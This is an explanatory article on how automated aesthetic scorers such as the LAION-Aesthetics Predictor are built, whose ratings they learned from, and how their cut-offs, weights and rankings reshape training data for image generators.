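# What automated aesthetic scorers reward when they select training data

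## What is an aesthetic scorer, and how does a cut-off reshape a training set?

An aesthetic scorer is a small machine-learning model that gives an image a single number meant to measure how good it looks. Developers of image and video generators use these models to score the pictures they collect from the web, often billions of them, then drop those below a cut-off and train the generator only on the rest. The score is a proxy for aesthetic quality, so any gap between the two affects which images the generator learns from.

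### How a generator learns from captioned images

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, and modern diffusion models use a training method called flow matching, as *Premier* (2026), a paper on personalised image generation, explains. Developers start with a large set of captioned images. At each training step they take an image x, draw a field of random noise ε, and blend the two as z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The model receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and must predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared error of this prediction. After enough training steps, the model can start from pure noise and move, a little at a time, towards an image that fits the prompt.

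The error is an average over the training set, so the make-up of the set matters. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) states that models of this kind "learn the data distribution", meaning how often each sort of picture occurs with each sort of caption. Suppose half the training images captioned "a house" show a house at sunset. A model that fitted the set perfectly would put about half its houses at sunset. If a filter removed most of the daytime houses, the same model would put a larger share of its houses at sunset. Real generators fit their data imperfectly and go through later stages of training, so the size of this effect in the finished product has to be measured.

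### Why developers filter scraped images

Most captioned images come from web crawls. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how they are usually collected. Software searches the pages stored by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for image tags and pairs each image with its alt text, the short description that a page's author can attach for people who use screen readers. Alt text makes a poor caption. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22.1% of images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had something uninformative, such as the word "blank". Many site owners write alt text to improve their search rankings.

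The pictures also include duplicates, unsafe material and images that have little to do with their captions. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) began with 2.9 billion image–text pairs and ended with 103.8 million, under 4% of the total. Nobody can look through billions of pictures by hand, so developers use a series of automatic filters, including the aesthetic scorer.

### What a scorer takes in and returns

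The best-known scorer, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor of 2022, takes an image's CLIP embedding as input, rather than its pixels, and predicts how much people would say they like the image on a scale from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-AESTHETICS*).

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image–text pairs, so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. The version of CLIP behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor produces embeddings of 768 numbers. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two embeddings are, and it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

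It is possible to get an aesthetic score out of embeddings without asking anyone to rate anything. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares each image's embedding, from a model similar to CLIP, with the embeddings of phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph" and with those of a set of contrasting phrases. A formula turns the two average similarities into a number between 0 and 1. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor learns from human ratings instead, but its form is just as simple:

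s(x) = w · e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the embedding of image x, w holds one weight for each of its 768 numbers, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the scores are close to people's ratings. Once the embeddings exist, scoring an image takes only 768 multiplications and a sum, so it is practical to score billions of images.

Standard CLIP models shrink an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keep only the central square, so the scorer never receives most of the fine detail or the edges of a wide picture. Because CLIP learned by matching images to captions, its embeddings hold a lot of information about what a picture shows, such as a lake, a wedding or an oil painting. If raters gave lakes better marks than staplers, the scorer can learn to give lakes higher scores in general, including badly photographed ones. A shortcut feature is a property like this, which goes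 with high ratings in the scorer's training data and raises the score whether or not it makes an image better.

### Preference models and technical quality measures

A preference model, such as PickScore, ImageReward or HPS, scores an image together with its prompt. It can give an attractive picture of a cat a low score if the prompt was for a dog, whereas an aesthetic scorer gives the picture the same score whatever the prompt. According to the summary in *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), PickScore's training data came from visitors to a web app, who typed prompts and chose the generated image they preferred. ImageReward's came from annotators, who ranked several images generated from the same prompt. Researchers, including Abdel Magid and colleagues, often call both kinds of scorer "reward models", which makes it easy to mistake a finding about PickScore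 for one about the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor.

Technical quality is distinct from aesthetic quality. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniPercept*, define aesthetic assessment by composition, style, emotion and overall appeal, and quality assessment by noise, blur, compression damage and other distortion. A sharp, clean photograph of a parking ticket does well on quality and poorly on aesthetics. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, decided against a blur filter partly because photographers blur backgrounds on purpose. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports separate filters for aesthetics and technical quality. One of the technical checks saves each image as a JPEG and counts the bytes per pixel, since an abnormally low count often means heavy compression or too little detail. This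 check doesn't measure beauty, but it could presumably also flag a spare line drawing, because flat areas compress well.

CLIP embeddings are also used in a separate filter that measures the cosine similarity between an image and its alt text and drops poorly matched pairs. Hong and colleagues audited this filter, so their results concern caption matching, not aesthetic scoring.

### The mathematics of a cut-off

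Let p(x) be the probability of drawing image x from the scraped pool, and let t be the cut-off. The filter keeps x if s(x) ≥ t. Write r for the fraction of the pool that passes. The new training distribution q is then

q(x) = p(x) / r if s(x) ≥ t, and q(x) = 0 otherwise.

Every surviving image becomes more common by the same factor, 1/r. An image that scores 7.2 gains nothing over one that barely passes.

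Now take some group of images g, say all landscapes, or all pictures whose captions mention men. Let a be the group's share of the pool and r(g) its retention rate, the fraction of its members that pass. After filtering,

new share of g = a × r(g) / r.

A cut-off multiplies each group's share of the dataset by the group's retention rate divided by the overall retention rate. If landscapes pass at twice the overall rate, their share doubles.

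An invented example shows how much the position of the cut-off matters. Groups A and B are the same size and their images are equally good, but the scorer is slightly biased toward A. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the mean is 5.3 for A and 5.0 for B.

| Cut-off | A kept | B kept | Ratio of A's rate to B's | A's share of the kept set |
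|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 94.5% | 84.1% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 5.0 | 72.6% | 50.0% | 1.45 | 59% |
| 5.5 | 34.5% | 15.9% | 2.2 | 68% |
| 6.0 | 8.1% | 2.3% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 6.5 | 0.82% | 0.135% | 6.1 | 86% |

A cut-off of 4.5 removes only the lowest scorers, so the two groups stay close to equal. A cut-off of 6.5 removes nearly all of group B, although the scorer's bias is the same 0.3 points. This happens because the imbalance grows toward the upper tails of the bell curves. With these numbers, the ratio of A to B images at a given score grows by a factor of about 3.3 for every additional point, so a strict cut-off selects from the region where the imbalance is worst. Even a gap of 0.1 points between the means would leave 1.05 A images for each B image at the lower cut-off and 1.9 at the upper one.

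Groups with the same average score can also pass a cut-off at different rates. Suppose two groups both average 5.0, but the first group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the second's 0.5. A cut-off of 4.5 keeps 80% of the first group and 84% of the second, but the first group passes a cut-off of 6.5 about 4.6 times as often. An audit that compares only mean scores would miss these differences.

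The invented numbers are close to real ones. Merchant and colleagues ran the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor over 39.1 million large images and got a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Their published counts imply a mean of about 4.9 and a standard deviation just under 0.5. The two highest of their ten score bands, which average 6.78 and 7.42, hold 9,433 images, or about one in 4,150. The cut-offs are also realistic. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports one that rises from 4.5 in the first stage of training to 6.5 in the last, though it uses a different scorer, so the numbers may not be comparable. Whether a given cut-off removes only a small share of low-scoring images also depends on the pool. A cut-off of 4.5 removed about half of the 2.37 billion English-captioned images Schuhmann applied it to.

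Auditors usually report the change in a group's share as pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which is the logarithm of the same ratio:

PMI(g, kept) = log [ r(g) / r ] = log [ new share of g / old share of g ]

A value of zero means that the filter left the group's share unchanged. A positive value means that the share grew, and a negative value means that it shrank. With natural logarithms, the invented example gives +0.06 for A and −0.06 for B at a cut-off of 4.5, and +0.54 and −1.26 at 6.5. The values at 6.5 are lopsided because a group that starts with half the pool can at most double its share, but its share can shrink by any factor. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used PMI on a text dataset to find which mentions of identity a list of banned words tended to remove. A high value in that paper meant a high chance of exclusion, so comparing two audits requires checking what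 the sign means in each. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, applied the method to aesthetic filtering, with groups defined by words in the captions.

PMI has several limits in such audits. It doesn't show absolute numbers. Taylor and colleagues found two caption terms with the same PMI of −0.95, but one appeared with 9,617 of the kept images and the other with 26. Its value also depends on the base of the logarithm, since −0.95 means that a share fell to 39% of its old value in natural logarithms and to 52% in base 2. It depends on the comparison pool too. Taylor and colleagues compared images that scored at least 6.5 with a dataset that already excluded everything below 4.5, so their figures omit the effect of the lower cut. Finally, PMI measures a filter's effect without showing that the filter was wrong. The whole shift in the invented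 example is bias because the groups are defined as equally good, but with real images someone has to establish separately that a shift is bias.

### Four uses of a score

Everything so far concerns filtering, which either keeps or discards each image. Developers also use the same kind of score in three other ways, and evidence about one use does not necessarily apply to the others.

Developers can also use a score to weight images, keeping a wide range but showing the model the high-scoring ones more often. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes its continuous aesthetic score as a flexible signal for building mixtures of training data with different needs for quality and coverage. Weighting multiplies a group's share of the training data by the group's average weight divided by the overall average weight. In the two-group example, if each image's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its score,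 one extra point makes an image count 2.7 times as much. Group A's average weight is then 1.35 times group B's, and no image is removed. A scorer too biased to use with a strict cut-off may therefore be acceptable for mild weighting.

A score can also serve as a reward when training the image generator. The model produces images, the scorer rates them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the ratings. The scorer's mistakes matter far more here than in filtering, because a filter can only choose among existing pictures, while a model in training can drift towards new ones that the scorer overrates. Abdel Magid and colleagues list failures that other researchers have reported when a score becomes the target of optimisation, including high-scoring images that ignore the prompt and a loss of diversity in which different starting noise leads to the same picture. Such results show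 the direction of a scorer's bias under strong optimisation, but they don't measure how much a minimum score of 4.5 changes a dataset.

Finally, researchers can use a score to judge finished outputs, either to compare two generators or to pick the best of several images made from one prompt (best-of-n selection). Neither use changes the generator. Taylor and colleagues point out that researchers use the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor both to curate training data and to evaluate generated images. This is circular, because a generator trained on images above a cut-off should do well on the scorer that set the cut-off, so a good result is weak evidence that people would like its pictures more. Cao and colleagues offer their own model as a training reward, an evaluation metric and a tool for describing datasets. A developer who used it for all three would need another measure, or human judges, to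 find out where it is wrong.

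## How was the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor built, and whose ratings did it learn?

LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded in 2021 to make open datasets and models. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion web images with their captions. Schuhmann made the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to find the good-looking images in that collection. He released two versions in 2022, and people who mention the predictor today usually mean the second, V2.

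### Earlier linear models

Others had already tried to predict beauty from CLIP embeddings with a linear formula. In December 2021, a developer posting as RiversHaveWings (2021) computed embeddings for AVA, a large set of rated photographs, and fitted a linear regression to their average ratings. This produced "a direction in CLIP latent space" (the space of embeddings), and moving a generated picture along it made the picture look more "aesthetic".

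V1 of LAION's predictor had the same form. LAION fitted it to about 4,000 AI-generated images that people had rated from 0 to 10 (in a later announcement, Schuhmann gave the number as 5,000). After looking at samples from LAION-5B, the predictor's developers concluded that all images scoring above 5 were aesthetically good and that those below 5 were of limited use for training image generators. They also averaged the embeddings of the images in each score band. Adding a high band's average to a text query's embedding made an image search return prettier results.

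### Five layers that reduce to one dot product

V2 takes an embedding of 768 numbers from CLIP ViT-L/14 and scales it to length 1. In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a port of the predictor to a library of image-quality measures, five layers turn the embedding into 1,024 numbers, then 128, 64, 16 and finally a single number. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants.

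Neural networks normally apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The code has four ReLU lines, but all four are commented out, so they never run. The only active operation between the layers is dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training and does nothing when the finished model scores an image.

Without nonlinear functions, the layers collapse into one. Write e for the embedding, W₁ to W₅ for the matrices and b₁ to b₅ for the constants. The first two layers compute

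W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again one matrix times e plus one list of constants. Repeating this for the remaining layers gives the formula introduced earlier,

s = w · e + b, with w = W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁

Here b combines all the constants. The five layers have 927,969 parameters, but the function they compute needs only 769. The extra layers may affect training, but they can't represent anything that one dot product couldn't. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier*, the documentation for a data-curation tool that offers the same predictor, calls the design a "Linear MLP". MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which usually includes nonlinear functions, so the name can make the predictor seem more flexible than it is.

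Because e has length 1, the formula can also be written as

s = |w| cos θ + b

where |w| is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and the embedding. The score depends only on this angle. A mountain lake and a wedding portrait receive the same score if their embeddings are at the same angle to w, however different they are otherwise.

A linear score also can't make the value of one property depend on another. Suppose CLIP's space has one direction for background blur and another for portraits. Blur then adds roughly as many points to a photographed document as to a portrait, even if raters liked it only in portraits. The predictor can treat the two cases differently only if the embedding already has a separate direction for blurred portraits.

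The released weight file has "linearMSE" in its name, which indicates that training minimised the mean squared error, the average of (s − y)² over the training images, where s is the predicted score and y is the human rating. A model trained this way estimates the average rating that images with similar embeddings received, so its scores depend heavily on who rated the images.

### Contest photographs, generated images and logos

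Schuhmann trained V2 on three sets of rated images. Taylor and colleagues traced where each set came from. The totals and shares in this table are calculated from their counts.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Total ratings, approximately | 54 million | 176,000 | 40,000 |
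| Raters | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012, *AVA*) built the Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) dataset to help software organise and search large photo collections by appeal. They collected the pictures and votes from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and members score the entries from 1 to 10. One contest, "Skyscape" in July 2010, told entrants to make the sky their subject. Its 136 entries drew 16,009 votes in a week and averaged 5.64 (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014, *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*). The site hid votes until the end of the contest, then awarded ribbons to the three entries with the highest averages.

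Murray and colleagues describe the voters as amateur and professional photographers "with a practiced eye". In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. This is weak evidence about the typical voter, because that ranking isn't limited to the votes in AVA and the most active members may differ from the rest.

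Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) is a set of AI-generated images that John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected with a bot on the chat service Discord. Volunteers typed prompts and rated the resulting pictures from 1 to 10. Pressman, writing as JD-P in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, says the data was for training models to guide image generators towards what people prefer. According to Biderman in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, the full collection has over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts. Many of the images never received a rating. The participants agreed to release their prompts, images and ratings into the public domain, but nobody asked the photographers and voters of dpchallenge.com for consent.

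The 50 most active SAC volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, or about 3,000 each. Pressman warns in his documentation that the participants were largely Western and educated, that many were open-source AI developers, and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy" and "esoteric". He also warns that the software the bot used to enlarge the pictures typically added ugly artefacts and often ruined the image. Some low ratings in SAC are therefore probably reactions to the failures of early image generators, which are rare in ordinary web photographs.

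Schuhmann collected LAION-Logos, the smallest set, to improve the predictor's performance on images that contain text. He gives its size as 15,000 images, but Taylor and colleagues counted 26,730 in the version he posted online, so it is unclear how many he trained on. Each rating in the posted table, *aesthetic logo ratings*, has two numbers, one for how professional the logo looks and one for how much the rater likes it. One account rated all of the first 40 logos in the table and was the only rater for many of them.

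Some entries have a rating of −1, which is outside the scale and presumably marks an image that the rater skipped or didn't consider a logo. The table's averages include these values. One drawing for a "slow food" emblem has preference ratings of 3, 4, −1 and −1, and its listed average is 1.25. Without the −1s, the average would be 3.5. If Schuhmann trained on these averages, the predictor was trained to give some unremarkable graphics very low scores. The effect is probably small, since logos make up only 6% of the training images.

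### How much each rater counted

Schuhmann included each dataset once, which implies that every image had the same weight in training regardless of how many people had rated it. AVA supplied about 99.6% of the votes but only 60% of the images, so a single SAC rating had about as much influence as 175 AVA votes. By the same arithmetic, SAC's 50 most active volunteers account for roughly 30% of the predictor's training data. For comparison, 27,557 members of dpchallenge.com left comments on AVA's photographs.

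An average of 210 votes has about one-fourteenth of the random error of a single vote, but training treated the two as equally reliable. The effect is limited because training fits only 769 numbers to over 140,000 SAC images, so much of the random error cancels out. The personal tastes of frequent raters don't cancel out, however. If someone who rated thousands of images always gave extra points to glowing fantasy castles, those extra points all pushed w in the same direction.

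### Votes on a theme and votes on a picture

The ratings also measure different things. SAC and LAION-Logos volunteers judged each picture on its own, while voters on dpchallenge.com judged photographs as contest entries, so a beautiful picture that ignored the theme could score poorly. Murray and colleagues found that voters disagreed less in contests without a set theme, and they suggest that voters in the other contests differed over how well the entries met the requirements.

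Contest averages also varied with the theme. Contests themed "Despair" averaged 4.79, "Fear" 4.80, "Bored" 4.81 and "Pain" 4.82. Murray and colleagues concluded that themes with negative emotions bias votes downward. They also criticised earlier research for taking such scores at face value, because without the context it is hard to know what a model trained on them has learned.

Taylor and colleagues point out that this could affect the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. To see how, suppose that a photograph's average vote is

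y = q + c

where q is its quality as a picture and c is an offset shared by all entries in the same contest. The predictor never receives the theme, but a picture's content can give it away. Entries in "Fear" probably have more dark rooms and frightened faces than most photographs. Training can reduce the error by giving those features negative weight, and the predictor will then mark down a frightened face in any image, including a superb film still from the web.

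The gap between "Fear" and "Skyscape" is 0.84 points, and even a small part of that would matter at a strict cut-off.

The gap may not be entirely due to a bias against gloomy pictures, though. The lowest-scoring contest was "At Rest", at 4.75, which isn't an obviously unpleasant theme. Abstract themes may just be harder to photograph well. The entrants matter too, since two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to previous award winners. Showing that the predictor learned such a bias would require testing it on pictures of equal quality but different mood, which Taylor and colleagues didn't do.

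AVA records which contest each photograph came from, so a developer could remove the offset by subtracting each contest's average rating before training. This would also erase any real differences in quality between contests. Schuhmann's announcement doesn't mention this step.

### Choices made by eye

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed these decisions through a trace ethnography, a method that uses the documents people left behind to work out how they made something. They used Schuhmann's announcement, the code and data repositories, the AVA paper and a ten-minute explanatory video. The video was unlisted on YouTube, and they found it only by searching LAION's Discord server.

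Schuhmann built the predictor alone. He trained several networks, and those with ReLU had slightly lower error than the linear one. He chose the linear model anyway because he preferred how it ranked images from LAION-5B. He chose the mix of training sets the same way, saying that "from [his] subjective taste" it was best to include each one once.

Choosing by eye was defensible, because the error figures measure how well a model predicts ratings of contest photographs, generated images and logos, while the predictor had to rank web images, most of which are none of these. A model with slightly higher error on the rated sets could well rank web images better. The weakness is that only one person compared the results, and he left no record of which images he looked at or how the alternatives differed.

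Taylor and colleagues go further and conclude that LAION designed the predictor to the taste of one Western man. That fairly describes how Schuhmann chose between candidates, but it overstates his influence on the scores, because all the candidates learned from ratings that came mostly from other people. The trace ethnography also relied on documents alone, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why he chose these three sets.

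Schuhmann encouraged others to improve the predictor by trying different architectures, newer CLIP models and larger sets of ratings. He also asked for volunteers to recreate the preparation of the training data, because he could no longer find his code for it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

### The dataset tiers and the first Stable Diffusion models

Schuhmann ran V2 on the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published six overlapping subsets, each containing all the stricter ones.

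| Minimum score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

About 1 in 1,900 images in the 4.5 tier scores 6.5 or higher. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 shrinks the dataset by a factor of 50, so a developer who picks a round number as the cutoff without checking the distribution can easily end up with far less data than expected.

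V1 and V2 scores aren't equivalent. Of LAION's English-captioned images, V1 scored 43% at 5 or higher and 15% at 6 or higher, compared with 25% and 0.5% for V2. One likely reason is that V2 learned mostly from AVA, where averaging many votes pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale, and nearly all photographs average between 2 and 8. V1's small training set may also have made its scores more extreme. The rule that images above 5 are good came from looking at V1's results, and the same cut-off was much stricter in V2.

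CompVis, the research group that trained the first Stable Diffusion models in 2022, used an aesthetic cut-off of 5 for versions 1.2 to 1.4, according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Version 1.1 had no aesthetic filter and trained for 237,000 steps on the English-captioned images at 256 × 256 pixels, then for 194,000 steps at 512 × 512 on a high-resolution subset. Version 1.2 continued from there for 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, were originally at least 512 pixels on each side, and had an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 each continued from version 1.2, for 195,000 and 225,000 steps, with the same aesthetic cut-off.

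About 63% of the training steps behind version 1.4 therefore used aesthetically filtered images, all after the model had trained on a broad, unfiltered range of web images. Comparing versions 1.1 and 1.2 can't isolate the effect of the aesthetic filter, because CompVis introduced the watermark filter at the same point and version 1.2 trained for more than twice as many steps in total.

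## Where do aesthetic scores enter current training pipelines?

CompVis trained the first Stable Diffusion models using one scorer and one cut-off, introduced at one point in training. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe more varied methods. Some developers still drop every image below a fixed score. Others raise the cut-off as training proceeds, pick the highest-scoring images within each category, or use the score to decide how often to train on an image. Several have also built their own scorers. The same bias in a scorer can change a training set slightly or drastically, depending on how the developer uses the score.

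### Fixed cut-offs

The MONET dataset has the simplest rule. Aubin and colleagues took most of its images from two web collections, LAION's English-captioned images and COYO, a similar set of 747 million image–text pairs. From these two they dropped every image that scored below 5.0 on LAION's open scorer or was smaller than 512 × 512 pixels, which left about 91 million of 2.85 billion images, or 3.2%. They don't report the effect of each rule separately, but Schuhmann's counts show that V2 of LAION's scorer gives roughly a quarter of LAION's English-captioned images a score of at least 5. If that rate holds for MONET's sources, only about one in eight of the images that passed the aesthetic cut-off was also large enough, so the size limit was probably the stricter rule.

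The cut-off applies to only part of the finished dataset. About 25 million images come from smaller collections, mostly photographs from Flickr, and nearly 14 million come from other image generators. Neither group had to reach 5.0, and together they make up 38% of MONET.

Aubin and colleagues also use the score when they remove near-duplicates. If two images differ only in cropping, colour or a watermark, they keep the one with the higher resolution and aesthetic score. This step removed 5.2 million images. Removing near-duplicates has little effect on which scenes the dataset contains, but choosing between them by score could favour a particular look, for example if the scorer rates more saturated copies higher.

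The filtering may have been less simple than the stated rule. Aubin and colleagues scored MONET with both LAION's scorer and an internal classifier, and both distributions jump sharply at 5, which they attribute to the cut-off. Filtering on one score would normally change the other's distribution gradually, because two scorers disagree about many images near the boundary. The internal classifier may therefore also have been used in the filtering, in which case outsiders can't fully reproduce the rule.

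HiDream.ai also used an open LAION scorer for its generator, HiDream-O1-Image. *HiDream-O1-Image* gives no cut-off, and it cites the code repository for V1, the earlier version that LAION fitted to a few thousand AI-generated images. V1 scores many more images above 5 than V2 does, so a published cut-off would be hard to interpret without knowing the version.

HiDream.ai collected slides, posters and documents to teach the generator typography and layout, then ran an aesthetic filter over its data. The company says the filter maintains stylistic diversity across realistic, artistic and design images, but it doesn't explain how. A single cut-off score could remove many of the slides it had collected, because V1 wasn't trained on people's ratings of real slides or documents.

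### Cut-offs that tighten during training

Developers usually train a generator on small images first and larger ones later, because small images take less computation. Many also tighten the aesthetic filter as image size increases. Mage-Flow's minimum score, for example, rose from 4.5 to 6.5. In *JoyAI-Image*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a generator from the Chinese retailer JD that follows this pattern. They required a score of at least 3.0 when training at a nominal 208 pixels, and at least 4.6 at 512 and 1,024 pixels. In later stages they added ArtiMuse, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) built to judge aesthetics. They kept images above 60 on ArtiMuse's scale for continued training, and above 65 for the pool from which human annotators chose the fine-tuning set.

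Song and colleagues don't name the scorer they used for the 3.0 and 4.6 cut-offs, so the numbers are hard to interpret. If it was the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a cut-off of 3.0 would remove almost none of the large images that Merchant and colleagues scored, and 4.6 would remove roughly a quarter. JoyAI-Image's technical quality filter was much stricter, keeping about 34% of images at 512 pixels and 20% at 1,024.

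That technical filter also seems to include an aesthetic preference for saturated colour. It combines measurements of brightness, detail, colour saturation and sharpness with three quality models. An image that narrowly fails can still pass under looser limits, but only if its colours are saturated enough. A muted or black-and-white photograph that narrowly fails is therefore rejected, regardless of its aesthetic score.

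The human annotators used a rubric that gave aesthetics 50% of the mark, "information density" 30% and purity of style 20%. A photograph of a single object on a plain background gets zero for density, even if it is technically excellent. Song and colleagues also had to correct some annotators who gave inflated marks to dark, artistic photographs and others who undervalued traditional art such as Chinese ink painting.

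Alibaba's Qwen team introduces its aesthetic filter later still, in the fifth of seven filtering stages described in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). The first four stages, for training at 256 pixels, remove duplicates, blurry or oversaturated images, and images that don't match their captions. The fifth stage, when training moves to 640 pixels, also adds filters for image quality and for unwanted elements such as watermarks. For the final fine-tuning, human annotators select images that are clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic.

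The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the next model. The team trained it at 256 and then 512 pixels without an aesthetic filter, then added one for a stage that mixes images of 512 and 1,024 pixels. For fine-tuning, they reused the earlier filters with stricter thresholds. Neither report names the scorer or gives a threshold.

The Qwen team's reason for this order is that early training needs a huge amount of data to teach basic visual abilities, while later training benefits from better data. A late filter affects the generator less than one applied from the start, because the generator still learns from low-scoring images, though only at low resolution. If the filter removes most pictures of cluttered kitchens, for instance, the generator has to learn the fine detail of a cluttered kitchen from small images of kitchens and large images of other things.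 None of these reports tests how well generators do this.

### Selection within categories

In Qwen-Image's last filtering stage, the team sorts images into a hierarchy of categories and keeps only those with the highest quality and aesthetic appeal in each. Unlike a single cut-off for all images, this method can preserve each category's share of the dataset if the developer keeps the same fraction of every category.

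In the earlier example of two equally good groups, A and B, a cut-off of 6.0 left A with 78% of the dataset. Keeping the top 10% of each group instead sets the cut-off at 5.94 for A and 5.64 for B, so the scorer's bias toward A no longer affects the balance between them.

The scorer can still bias selection within a category. If it overrates sunsets, the landscapes that remain will mostly be sunsets, even though landscapes keep their share of the dataset. Finer categories reduce this problem if the images are sorted accurately. The Qwen team doesn't say what fraction of each category it keeps, and a fraction that varied between categories would let the scorer's bias affect the balance between them.

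### Scores as sampling weights

Baidu's ERNIE team uses scores to decide how often its generator sees each image. According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), a classifier first assigns every image in the pool to one of 10,000 categories, and the team's own scorer, ERNIE-Image-Aes, then rates the images. The sampling has two steps:

1. Each category gets a weight that depends on its number of images and its aggregate aesthetic score.
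2. Within a category, images with higher scores are more likely to appear.

The probability of drawing image x from category c is therefore

P(x) = V(c) × v(x) / (sum of v over all images in c)

where V(c) is the category's weight, scaled so that all the categories' weights add up to 1, and v(x) is a weight based on the image's own score. The team doesn't publish the formulas for V and v.

The effect depends heavily on those formulas. Suppose landscapes and instructional diagrams each have a million images, with average scores of 6 and 4. If V is proportional to the average score, landscapes supply 60% of the training samples instead of 50%. If V grows exponentially, as e^s for an average score s, they supply 88%. A single cut-off of 5.5 would favor landscapes far more than either formula. If scores in each category had a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off would keep 84% of the landscapes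 and about one diagram in 740, making the dataset 99.8% landscapes.

Weighting by category is milder than a cut-off, but unlike Qwen-Image's final stage, it deliberately gives more weight to whole categories that score well. The ERNIE team wants to preserve rare concepts and takes particular care over captions for slides, diagrams and screenshots. If these images score low, the category weights work against that aim. The team also mentions filtering by score, so some images may never reach the sampling stage.

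### Scorers trained on comparisons

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was trained on ratings on a scale, while two newer scorers were trained on comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two images. The ERNIE team argues that annotators' standards drift during a session, so the same rating can mean different things at the beginning and the end. Choosing between two images doesn't require remembering a scale. Comparisons also avoid the differences between contests that affect AVA's ratings, as long as annotators always answer the same question.

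Tencent built WeLM-Image for its WeChat app and scores images with an internal model inspired by Elo ratings, a system for ranking chess players. In the standard Elo system, the expected probability that image A beats image B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. After the comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets the size of the steps. If A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,700, A's expected chance of winning is 24%. With K = 32, A gains about 24 points for a win and drops about 8 for a loss, so surprising results change the ratings most. Once enough comparisons have produced a ranking, a model can learn to predict the ratings of images that nobody has compared.

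*WeLM-Image* describes the same two steps of ranking and then training a scorer. People or other models judged whether images were "visually appealing and trainable", so the score mixes beauty with usefulness for training and may partly reflect another model's judgements. Tencent's filters reduced a pool of about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion, but they also cover size, blur, duplicates and unsafe content, so it is unclear from the totals how many images the aesthetic score removed.

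The ERNIE team first tried Elo ratings, but these needed too many comparisons per image to become stable. The team switched to a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs images with similar records. Close matches produce a reliable ranking sooner, because the result of comparing an excellent image with a terrible one is nearly certain and adds little information. Each annotator completed a whole tournament alone, because annotators who shared one produced inconsistent results. The team then fine-tuned ArtiMuse on the labels to create ERNIE-Image-Aes.

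Annotators also had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement before labelling. The team found that people's aesthetic sensitivity varies considerably and that training doesn't reliably improve it. Such a test makes the labels more consistent, but whoever set it decided whose taste would count.

Both scorers are also limited because comparisons show which images in a pool people prefer, but not whether any of them are good. If the pool contained only blurry screenshots, the best tenth would still rank highest. A cut-off on this kind of score is therefore meaningful only relative to the images that the annotators compared.

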